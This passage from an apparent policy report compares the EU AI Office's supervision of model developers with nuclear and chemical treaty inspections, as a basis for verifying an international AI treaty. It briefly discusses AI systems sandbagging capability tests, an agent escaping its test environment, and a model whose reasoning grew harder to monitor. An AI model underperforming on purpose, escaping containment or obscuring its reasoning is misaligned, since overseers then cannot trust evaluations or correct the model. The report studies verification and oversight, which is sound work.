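A company that leaves the EU market loses its sales there, whereas a state that leaves a treaty keeps its chips, models and engineers. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, a state could complete two 42-day training runs on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example. An AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period, with inspections throughout.

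### What happens after a breach

An international body with the Commission's power to fine would need a government to collect the money. If that government had approved the breach, it could refuse to collect the fine or reimburse the company for it.

North Korea showed how little inspectors can do once they have found a problem. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once. Samples from its plant at Yongbyon indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two disguised structures nearby that seemed to hold the resulting waste. When the IAEA asked to visit them, North Korea replied that they were military sites. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection, a rarely used procedure for visiting places that routine inspections don't cover. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT.

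The IAEA's board declared North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply but could not force it to. The United States then negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon, but North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the inspectors had done their job, since they detected, investigated and reported the violation. An AI inspectorate could likewise do its job well and still fail to stop a violation.

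The Security Council would be even less useful against the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. If either broke the limits, the main penalty would probably be that the other stopped observing them too. This could deter a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race, but it is a drastic response to a minor breach. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

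Under the EU rules, refusing to answer is a breach in itself. A similar rule would be useful in a treaty because a state that is hiding something will usually refuse access before inspectors can prove what it has done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a treaty could define such a refusal as a violation and let the other parties presume that it conceals a more serious one.

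### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a more suitable framework for such systems.

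The Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so Chapter V still applies to a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public, even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether Chapter V applies to a model built only for a defence ministry, and a member state could argue that the Act must not interfere with its national security.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves out the armed forces, which makes sense for a law about products on a common market. In a treaty between rivals, the same exclusion would remove what they most want to check. A government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks would learn little from inspecting its rival's consumer chatbots. It would also worry about relabelling. North Korea tried to keep inspectors away from its nuclear waste sites by calling them military, and under a treaty that copied Article 2(3), a government might put a training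 run out of inspectors' reach by assigning it to the defence ministry.

Even a government that wanted to open only its civilian AI work to inspection would find it hard to separate that work from its military work. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) describes the boundaries of military exclusions as porous at best, because the same technology serves both purposes. According to Daley, one cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked how the cluster was used might also learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and which facilities its security services depend on.

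In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that a treaty would have to cover even very sensitive military and intelligence uses. They still expect that states could verify rules on computation in data centres, but only after about five years of serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited. A treaty might therefore do best to cover large training runs in every data centre, including military ones, and leave the behaviour of weapons to other agreements.

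### Secrecy with a government's help

A company that deceives the Commission has to worry about its employees and about the police and courts of the country where it operates. When the government itself orders the deception, the police and courts are on its side. An engineer who reports a company to Brussels may lose a job, but one who reveals a secret state programme may go to prison for espionage. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work against a state. Much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

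Governments also have more ways to disguise a site. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, covered a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert with a concrete pad and used the pad for vehicle maintenance. An intelligence service could similarly buy chips through front companies and install them in a building with an ordinary industrial purpose.

A state can also control an inspector's access to a company. When the IAEA wants access to an American site under the Additional Protocol, the US government must first give the site's owner or operator written notice, according to the statute published by Counsel Stack, which gives the government control over the visit. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count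 as a court or law-enforcement body, but few Chinese companies would risk giving it data without asking the government first.

The AI Office writes directly to a provider or its EU representative. A treaty body could do the same only if each state in the treaty had agreed to let its companies answer and to punish those that did not. Without that agreement, a company could be penalized in its own country for answering honestly.

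### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Suppose a government declares a data centre and says its chips only run a chatbot for customers. The declaration is incorrect if the chips are also training a new model, and incomplete if the government has a second data centre that it never mentioned.

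The AI Office mostly checks whether the information providers give it is correct, because its powers concern models and providers that it already knows about. It can rely on this because a company has to show a model to customers to earn money from it, whereas a government can benefit from a model that it never shows to anyone.

Suppose a state declares 100 data centres, one of them breaks the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random:

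Chance of visiting the right one = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

If the breach is at a site that the state did not declare, inspecting all 100 declared sites will not find it. The table gives the chance that inspectors visit at least one offending site.

| Where the breach is | 20 sites inspected | 50 sites inspected | All 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one declared site | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| At three declared sites | 49% | 88% | 100% |
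| At an undeclared site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach when they are in the right place. If they recognise it only half the time, the 20 percent chance falls to 10 percent. If the breach continues at one declared site and inspectors draw a new random sample of 20 sites each year, their chance of visiting that site rises from 20 percent in the first year to 49 percent within three years.

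More inspections of declared sites also give a cheating state more reason to put its violation somewhere else. To find it, inspectors need outside information and the right to visit the places it points to. If satellite images and chip purchases pointed to 10 buildings, one of which contained the violation, a treaty right to visit four of them would raise the chance of finding it from zero to 40 percent.

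A state could also hide work at a site that it has declared. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of accounting for all the computing done in known data centres from that of making sure that nobody has hidden data centres. In the 1980s, Iraq's nuclear scientists hid work at both declared and undeclared sites.

### Iraq's hidden programme

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Al Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. They had routine access only to agreed points inside those facilities. Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and enriched uranium in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had never visited. Iraq was also building larger, undeclared plants elsewhere in the country, and some were already operating.

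The IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme for years. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in the defeated country. Until then, inspectors had concentrated on checking that declared material was still where it should be, and Rosenthal and colleagues describe them as "essentially inattentive" to undeclared material.

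Iraq violated its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of its preparation broke no reporting rule. A state had to give the IAEA details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and several large Iraqi plants had not reached that point. Iraq did not have to report factories that made enrichment equipment, because they contained no nuclear material. Foreign suppliers did not have to report the equipment they sold. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that fell outside the reporting rules because it was not yet pure enough.

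At least one government had suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about it. The agency could request special inspections, but member states regarded them as confrontational and expected compelling evidence first.

The AI Act's duty to notify starts late. By the time a developer has to announce a large training run, a state could have built a data centre, bought the chips and hired the staff.

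### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could fix some of these problems under its existing agreements, for example by asking earlier for the plans of new plants. Others required new legal authority, so the agency's board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq.

| | Under the original agreements | With an Additional Protocol |
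|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | The whole fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, research that uses no nuclear material, and plans for the next ten years |
| Equipment | No duty to report its manufacture or export | Reports on the manufacture and export of listed items |
| Access at declared sites | Agreed points in declared facilities | Every building on the site |
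| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, in rare cases | Visits to resolve a question or an inconsistency |
| Environmental samples | Only where inspectors already had access | At other locations too |

The Arms Control Association stresses that inspectors can visit any facility, declared or not, to investigate inconsistencies in a state's declaration. They normally give 24 hours' notice. In that time, a state would struggle to remove the traces of uranium enrichment, which inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and analysing single particles, but it could easily stop a training run and delete the files.

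The Protocol was also a compromise with industry. Its lists leave out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and inspectors do not systematically check exports. A similar compromise over AI would do more damage, because advanced AI chips are dual-use.

With this extra access, the IAEA can sometimes conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, including any the state had not declared. The IAEA reports that it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material. The evaluations take years, so this does not mean the IAEA suspected those states of cheating. But even with wide access and decades of experience, it is hard to establish that a state has declared all its material.

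An AI treaty should give inspectors the right to look for undeclared sites from the start, instead of leaving states to negotiate that right for six years after a hidden program is discovered, as happened with Iraq.

### Uranium, model weights and chips

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. They weigh the material at a plant, add deliveries, subtract shipments, and compare the total with what they find on the next visit. If 10 kilograms are missing, someone has to explain where they went.

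If a state promised to delete a model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy of the weights but could not show that no others existed. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, and Harack and colleagues consider them easier to control than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. But counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, and a cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to training a prohibited model within a day.

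The 42-day training run in the earlier example would take 14 days on 60,000 chips instead of 20,000, so it could begin and end between two monthly inspections. Daley points out that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors would therefore need records made while the chips are running.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute, so a limit on training compute would need regular revision.

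### Is a state's compliance mostly company compliance?

Supporters of the EU model can reply that these differences matter less than they seem. Most frontier models come from a few companies that train them in large data centres. A government that joined a treaty would comply mainly by regulating those companies, much as the Commission does. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China in which national law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would check them.

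This argument is good as long as governments want their companies to comply. Suppose a treaty requires developers to test new models for help with biological weapons. A government has its own reasons to want these tests, and the most likely violator is a company that cuts corners to release a product sooner. The AI Office's methods would suit most of the daily work. Other states would still want to check the national regulator because, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* warns, a country that inspects its own laboratories may go easy on them.

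The argument fails when the government itself wants the prohibited model. Frontier training is concentrated today partly because nobody has a reason to hide it. Scher and Thiergart expect that under a ban, cheating states would spread their training across many smaller data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

A single hidden site could defeat the treaty's limit if it were set low, but not if it were set high. At half their peak speed, 5,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips in the earlier example would take about 47 days to perform 10^25 operations and almost 13 years to perform 10^27. Twenty such sites working together could complete the larger run in about eight months if they lost little efficiency by being far apart. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that this will be possible.

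A state that wanted to break a high limit would have to hide around 100,000 chips, or fewer of a newer type, along with their power supply and the people who run them. Rival intelligence services would have a fair chance of noticing. With a high limit, verification therefore mostly consists of supervising known companies, at least until better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

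A government could also take over a company's work without hiding any chips. It might classify a project inside a commercial laboratory or nationalise the laboratory. The engineers and data centres would stay the same, but a regulator working under rules like the EU's could immediately lose its access. To prevent this, a treaty would have to give inspectors access to a data centre regardless of who owns it or which ministry is using it.

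## Have international inspectors worked inside private companies before?

Inspectors from the European Commission have worked inside private nuclear plants since the 1960s, and inspectors from a global treaty body have visited commercial chemical plants since the late 1990s. The nuclear case is closer to the EU's AI regime because the Commission, which now supervises AI developers, also collects evidence in nuclear plants for the IAEA. The chemical treaty has no regional regulator, so its inspectors depend on each government for access to plants.

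### The Commission's nuclear inspectors

Six European states signed the Euratom Treaty in 1957 to develop civil nuclear energy together. The treaty requires the Commission to verify that nobody in the member states diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Companies have to describe their plants to the Commission, keep records of the material they use or produce, and show those records to inspectors.

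The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places and data, and to all people who deal with nuclear material, as far as their task requires. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, but not before later ones. The country's officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

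If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice to order it, and the President has three days to decide. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in. In May 1991, a minister told the British Parliament that the Commission had never applied for such an order for a British installation (Hansard, 1991).

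The AI Office has no comparable right of entry when it supervises models. EU lawmakers could create one based on Euratom's, but it would apply only to data centres inside the EU.

Euratom's inspectors lose access to nuclear material only while a state is specially processing it for defence, or once the state has then placed it in a military establishment. Until that processing begins, the treaty forbids any distinction based on what the material is for. An AI treaty could similarly keep a data centre open to inspectors until the armed forces took it over. That rule would be easier to abuse, however, because chips can switch to military work within a day, while uranium has to go through a physical process before inspectors lose access.

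Article 83 lists the sanctions against companies in order of severity:

- a warning
- the withdrawal of financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under outside administrators
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The list of sanctions contains no fines. The harshest sanction takes away what the company needs to operate. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be losing its chips, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power to take them away.

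### The Lingen case

In May 1990, a nuclear fuel plant in Lingen, Germany, sent about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. The plant belonged to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, whose American parent company regularly supplied it with uranium and took back the empty containers. The European Commission's *90/413/Euratom* (1990) describes how workers left a pallet with two partly full containers near the empty ones and forgot about it. Three days later, another employee assumed these were empty too and replaced their radioactivity labels. An ordinary lorry took them to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. The parent company's staff discovered the uranium during a routine radiation check, and the Lingen plant told the Commission the next day.

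The company had failed to record the change in its stock and to announce the export in advance. The general rule required advance notice only for shipments above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. For uranium like this, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395² ≈ 0.19 effective kilograms

The shipment was far below the threshold, but the Commission had set a stricter rule for this plant that also covered smaller exports. An AI regulator could likewise set a stricter rule for a developer that often trains models just below a compute threshold.

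The Commission accepted that the mistake was unintentional but considered a warning too weak, so it placed the company under administration for four months. The administrators could read every document, enter every office, and give any instruction to managers and staff, but only in matters of safeguards. Their main task was to check the plant's internal rules and make sure people followed them. The Commission needed the German government's agreement to its choice of administrators, and the government gave it in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990).

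The company challenged the sanction in October. Under the Euratom Treaty, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) required immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. The delay probably did little harm, because the company had already tightened its procedures and did not object to the administrators staying. The Court ruled on the sanction itself (1993) two years after the administrators had left. An uncooperative company could have kept them out until then. An appeal under the AI Act does not automatically suspend a sanction.

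A Spanish company, Enusa, made almost the same mistake in 1997 and received only a warning. It sent about 82 kilograms of uranium to General Electric in North Carolina in containers that its staff believed were empty. One employee had noticed that six drums were missing and deleted them from the inventory. In *97/873/Euratom* (1997), the European Commission gave weight to the company's good record and required a report on improvements within three months, followed by inspections.

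In both cases, the American recipient found the uranium before the sender or the inspectors noticed it was gone. Euratom's inspectors did find shortcomings in the accounts at Dounreay, a British government nuclear site in Scotland, in 1991, and the European Commission held a hearing on them the following year. But the two shipping errors show how much inspectors benefit when someone else holds a matching record. A secret training run has no recipient who might report it, and the AI Office cannot demand matching records from cloud and electricity companies.

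### How Euratom's evidence reaches the IAEA

Five Euratom members, including West Germany and Italy, signed the NPT in 1969 but refused to ratify it until the IAEA had agreed to work with Euratom's existing inspectors. The two organisations and the member states signed an agreement in April 1973 after seven rounds of negotiation, according to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*. The agreement covers members without nuclear weapons. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with the IAEA, although Euratom inspects its civil plants too.

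The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973) sets out the roles of plant operators, Euratom and the IAEA. Plant operators report to Euratom, which checks their reports, keeps central accounts, and sends the IAEA a list of changes every month. Both organisations examine each plant's design and agree on where inspectors will measure material. Euratom then inspects the plant, and IAEA inspectors join some of these visits. Under the original agreement, they were to observe Euratom's inspectors whenever that was enough for their purposes. Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers from joint visits and its reports on the rest.

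Companies also got some protection for their secrets. The IAEA can read especially sensitive plant designs at Euratom's offices without taking copies away. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, Euratom or the state can ask for a separate accounting zone around it, where inspectors measure what goes in and out.

The agreement also limits how much time the IAEA can spend on routine inspections. For a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel, the annual limit is:

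Maximum inspection = 100 + 0.4 × E person-days

E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant that processes 250 tonnes of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment has an E of 400, so inspectors can spend up to 260 person-days there. With a formula like this, companies know in advance how large the burden can become. An AI treaty could base one on the number of chips in a data centre, but its parties would need to revise the formula often as chips improved.

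### Did Europe inspect itself?

During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would let Western Europe inspect itself. West Germany was the main worry because it had the industry to build nuclear weapons and belonged to Euratom.

The 1973 agreement addresses this objection by requiring the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings with "independent measurements and observations". Fischer, an IAEA official, described a thin layer of IAEA sampling on top of a "fatter" layer from Euratom. The IAEA can take duplicates of some of Euratom's samples and check whether the results match.

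Suppose Euratom takes 100 samples and someone falsifies 10 of the results. If the IAEA retests 20 randomly chosen samples, it has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance falls to 20 percent. Retesting a small share of the samples is therefore a good way to detect widespread cheating, but it may miss a single falsified sample. It also works only if nobody can predict which samples the IAEA will choose.

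The agreement lets the IAEA do less at a plant if Euratom's own checks are effective. One test is how independent the plant's operator is of Euratom. That test makes sense if the main danger is a dishonest company, but it does not reassure a rival country that suspects the governments behind Euratom. Euratom's structure partly addresses this concern. Its inspectors work for the Commission, so a German government that wanted to cheat would also have had to deceive or recruit inspectors from other countries. If all the members cheated together, only the IAEA's own measurements could expose them.

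Using two sets of inspectors, from the IAEA and Euratom, was expensive. Thorstensen and Chitumbo (1995), in *Safeguards in the European Union*, report that the IAEA was using 450 person-days a year at one uranium fuel plant in Germany. In 1990 the two organisations together probably analysed more than 600 samples, when about half as many would have been enough.

In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Under its principle of "one job, one person", a single inspector from either organisation can do a task for both, with quality checks on the work. Inspectors had often done this informally already, according to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA*. Euratom's staff could now install and remove sealed cameras for the IAEA, because the cameras would show signs of tampering. The two organisations reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

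The IAEA's work at the German plant fell to 65 person-days a year. Across the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, it fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to 1,200, though two large plants had also closed.

IAEA Director General Hans Blix told the agency's board in June 1992 that the IAEA would accept a partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA has to be able to assure all its members, including those that distrust Europe, that nobody has diverted nuclear material, so it still has to meet its own inspection criteria and reach its own conclusions. An international AI body could use the AI Office's work in the same way, but it would need enough staff and access to discover when that work was wrong.

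### Inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 member states. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They visit ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses. For example, thiodiglycol can be used to make ink or mustard gas.

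Every member must have a national authority. Companies declare their relevant plants and chemicals to their own government, and the authority passes the declarations to the OPCW. The OPCW decides which sites to visit and sends its own inspectors, with government officials as escorts. The convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. It allows only tiny amounts of the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, for purposes like medical research. The table shows the main rules for chemicals that industry uses in larger amounts.

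| Chemical | Annual amount above which a plant must declare | Annual amount above which inspectors can visit | Notice of a visit | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol and similar ingredients of weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Phosgene and others that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

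The convention also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year. For the two lower-risk groups together, the maximum is three plus 5 percent of the declared plants, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such plants would receive at most eight inspections a year. If the OPCW chose plants at random, a given plant would have an 8 percent chance of a visit each year and about a 57 percent chance over ten years. That may be tolerable for a chemical plant, which is hard to move and leaves traces, but inspectors who came once a decade would almost certainly miss a training run.

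### Trade secrets and managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would see valuable recipes and processes. The convention therefore allows "managed access", under which the host state limits what inspectors see but must still let them check compliance. In a challenge inspection, the state can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. It can also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains chemicals listed in the convention, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If the state withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

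If an inspector leaks a secret anyway, the OPCW is not liable. The US law implementing the convention partly fills this gap by letting a company sue the US government over the loss, and the government can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An AI treaty would probably need a similar arrangement, with much larger sums at stake, because a rival with a copy of a model's weights has the finished product, while an inspector who learns part of a chemical process may still be unable to reproduce it.

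### Consent and warrants in the United States

Most leading AI developers are American, so it matters how US law treats international inspectors on private property. The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that even workplace safety inspectors usually need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires the US government to ask a plant's owner or operator for consent before an inspection. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. It has to show that the inspection fits the convention's rules and that inspectors chose the plant on neutral grounds, but not that anyone suspects a violation. For a challenge inspection, in which another state alleges a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant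 based on probable cause, and a foreign government's secret intelligence might not convince an American judge that probable cause exists.

Under the same law, the president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, so the United States would break its treaty obligations by refusing a valid request, but inspectors would still be unable to enter. An AI treaty would have to settle this conflict before ratification, especially as the US government has already invoked national security to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

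### The challenge inspection no state has requested

Routine inspections cover declared plants. To deal with undeclared activity, any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, a board of 41 states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Otherwise the inspected state has no right to refuse, though it can manage inspectors' access.

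Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The host state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. Traces of a nerve agent may survive this delay, but a company could delete the files from a training run before inspectors get in.

No state has requested a challenge inspection in more than 25 years. A government that asks for one makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and helps its rival if inspectors find nothing. It also invites a request against itself. When Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018, it asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England and did not request an inspection in Russia.

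The inspection power may still have deterred violations, but nobody knows whether a powerful country would let the inspectors in. The IAEA's Additional Protocol avoids part of the problem because the IAEA itself decides when to request access, so no government has to accuse another. An AI treaty should also let its inspectors decide when to request access.

### What the AI Office could supply

The AI Office could do for an international AI inspectorate part of what Euratom does for the IAEA. The office is independent of the companies it supervises and already collects their documentation and incident reports. If it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, the inspectorate could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, much like retesting duplicate samples.

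The 1973 agreement specifies which information Euratom must pass on. The AI Act was not written for this kind of sharing. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable arrangements, but does not mention international organisations. A treaty would have to create a clear right to share it with them.

The AI Office could establish much less about how a developer trained its model, because it has no equivalent of weighing the uranium. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors re-run parts of a declared training run on a separate cluster that both sides have secured, and use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They expect that states will be able to evade these checks until research improves them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat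 oversight as one of three complementary approaches, alongside technical proofs and checks built into the computing infrastructure.

Euratom also has the advantage that the plants it inspects are in its member states, where courts and police must help its inspectors get in. The AI Office can demand documents about a model that a company trained in Texas, but it cannot send anyone to the data centre. An international body could rely on the Office for evidence about models on the EU market, but it would need its own inspectors, or an American regulator as independent as Euratom, to inspect the site where such a model was trained.

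## Which parts of the EU regime would transfer, and what would have to be added?

A treaty could copy the EU's document formats and rules for counting compute almost unchanged. Most other parts of the regime would work between states only if the host state cooperated, because its government controls access to the developer and its data centres. Fines would not work against a state. Even together, the parts that transfer could not show that a state had kept within a limit on training, so a treaty would also need physical and technical checks.

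| Component | Verdict between states | Main change a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Works unchanged as a common measure | Stricter counting if it becomes a limit |
| Notification | Needs a cooperative host state | A trigger other than the EU market |
| Documentation formats | Work unchanged | Common scoring rules for safety tests |
| Incident reports | Need a cooperative host state | A duty to report harmless escapes too |
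| Model evaluation | Needs a cooperative host state, except for tests of released models | Access to weights and training records |
| Whistleblower channel | Needs a cooperative host state | Protection abroad for people who report their own government |
| Graduated measures | Need a cooperative host state | Deadlines for each step |
| Fines | Fail | Consequences that other states can impose themselves |

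### Thresholds, notification and documents

Rival governments can adopt the EU's rules for counting training operations without trusting each other, because the arithmetic is the same everywhere. If they used the EU's compute threshold as a cap on training, however, they would have to narrow the 30 percent margin of error and count the compute that went into a larger parent model.

States would also have to decide whether a compute limit addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart use compute as a stand-in for risk. They suggest that governments might ideally approve each project on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, but the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for this. They add that states may later need to limit the compute used after initial training or for running finished models. Baker and colleagues warn that a state can obey a technical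 rule perfectly without the rule achieving its purpose.

Notification would have to cover every training run above the threshold, including runs in government laboratories. The requirement would be useful even though a state that planned to cheat would ignore it, because failing to announce a run would itself be a violation. Another state that discovered such a run would have to show only its size, not its purpose.

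The EU's documentation format already covers most of the figures inspectors would want to compare. But a government might withhold details of a model's architecture as a military secret. That would make the compute figure harder to check, because compute depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

### Companies set their own safety criteria

Safety reports are much harder to compare than compute figures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Code of Practice lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the Code requires a justification, providers have a lot of discretion over what counts as adequate.

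One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refuses a task in a capability test, the tester cannot tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, but this choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes and 40 percent if they count as failures. If two countries counted refusals differently, a treaty that banned the release of models scoring above 50 percent would allow this model in one country and forbid it in the other.

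Other choices depend on how much risk a company will accept. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle questions like this.

She proposes that the regulator maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a company has to make such a judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, the company would state what it chose and why, but the taxonomy would not prescribe the choice. The AI Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. It could build a first version from documents that companies have already published.

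This should be easier for rival governments to accept than a common safety standard, because they would not have to agree on what "safe" means. It would also be cheap. But a binding limit on capabilities would need a single rule for scoring refusals, and the taxonomy could not show whether a company's answers were true.

### Incidents, tests and insiders

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If an agent escaped its test environment but harmed nobody, the developer might conclude that no serious incident had occurred and so not report it. Other states would want to know about such near misses because the next escape might do damage.

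A host state could also suppress a report, for example to avoid revealing that a laboratory had weak defences. A treaty could require the victim's government to report as well, but this would help only when an incident spread beyond the developer's own network.

Testing released models needs the least cooperation, because any government can buy access to one, but the results may be unreliable. Outside evaluators can typically only send prompts and read the answers, and cannot examine the weights or the model's internal activity (Future of Life Institute, 2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, warned that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without the testers noticing. A government that wanted to hide a model's abilities could train it to fail the inspectors' tests. Inspectors would therefore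 need the kind of access that the Commission can demand from a provider, and the host state would have to allow it.

Researchers disagree about how much insiders would help. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, but a large project is harder to keep secret than a small one. If 300 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 78 percent. With 30 people, it is 14 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, and a state that chose its staff for loyalty would probably be less likely to be reported.

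A treaty could fairly easily include the EU's whistleblower tool, but the legal protection behind it would not work against a hostile host state. Other members could offer asylum to people who report a secret programme, though this would do little for anyone who could not leave the country.

### Orders and penalties

The EU's sequence of questions, tests and orders would suit an inspectorate because technical evidence is often ambiguous. If a data centre used 3 percent more electricity than its declared work explained, the cause could be a faulty meter or a hidden training run. Inspectors might ask for an explanation within a week, then visit the site, and then interview its engineers. The treaty would need a deadline for each step, because otherwise a state could delay until a hidden run was over.

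Only the host state could carry out an order to stop training or withdraw a model, though some technical devices could enforce such orders directly, for instance by preventing chips from working together. Baker and colleagues advise caution with checks that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. Without that safeguard, an error or a political quarrel could shut down a country's data centres.

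Fines would not work against states, which could refuse to pay. A treaty could still require each member to fine companies that broke the rules, which would help when a company acted against its government's wishes.

### Checking declarations

The most demanding duties in the EU regime rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that three think tanks, in their November open letter to EU leaders, also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, particularly those about compute use and evaluation results. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. Such checks could have exposed the developer in the earlier example, which declared 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion.

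To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips, establish what the chips had been used for, and confirm that the model they tested was the one deployed.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that states declare their AI chips, or that inspectors record new chips at the factory. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none are removed. Suppose factory records show that a state received 520,000 chips. Inspectors count 500,000 in its data centres and confirm that it scrapped 10,000. The state would then have to explain what happened to the other 10,000.

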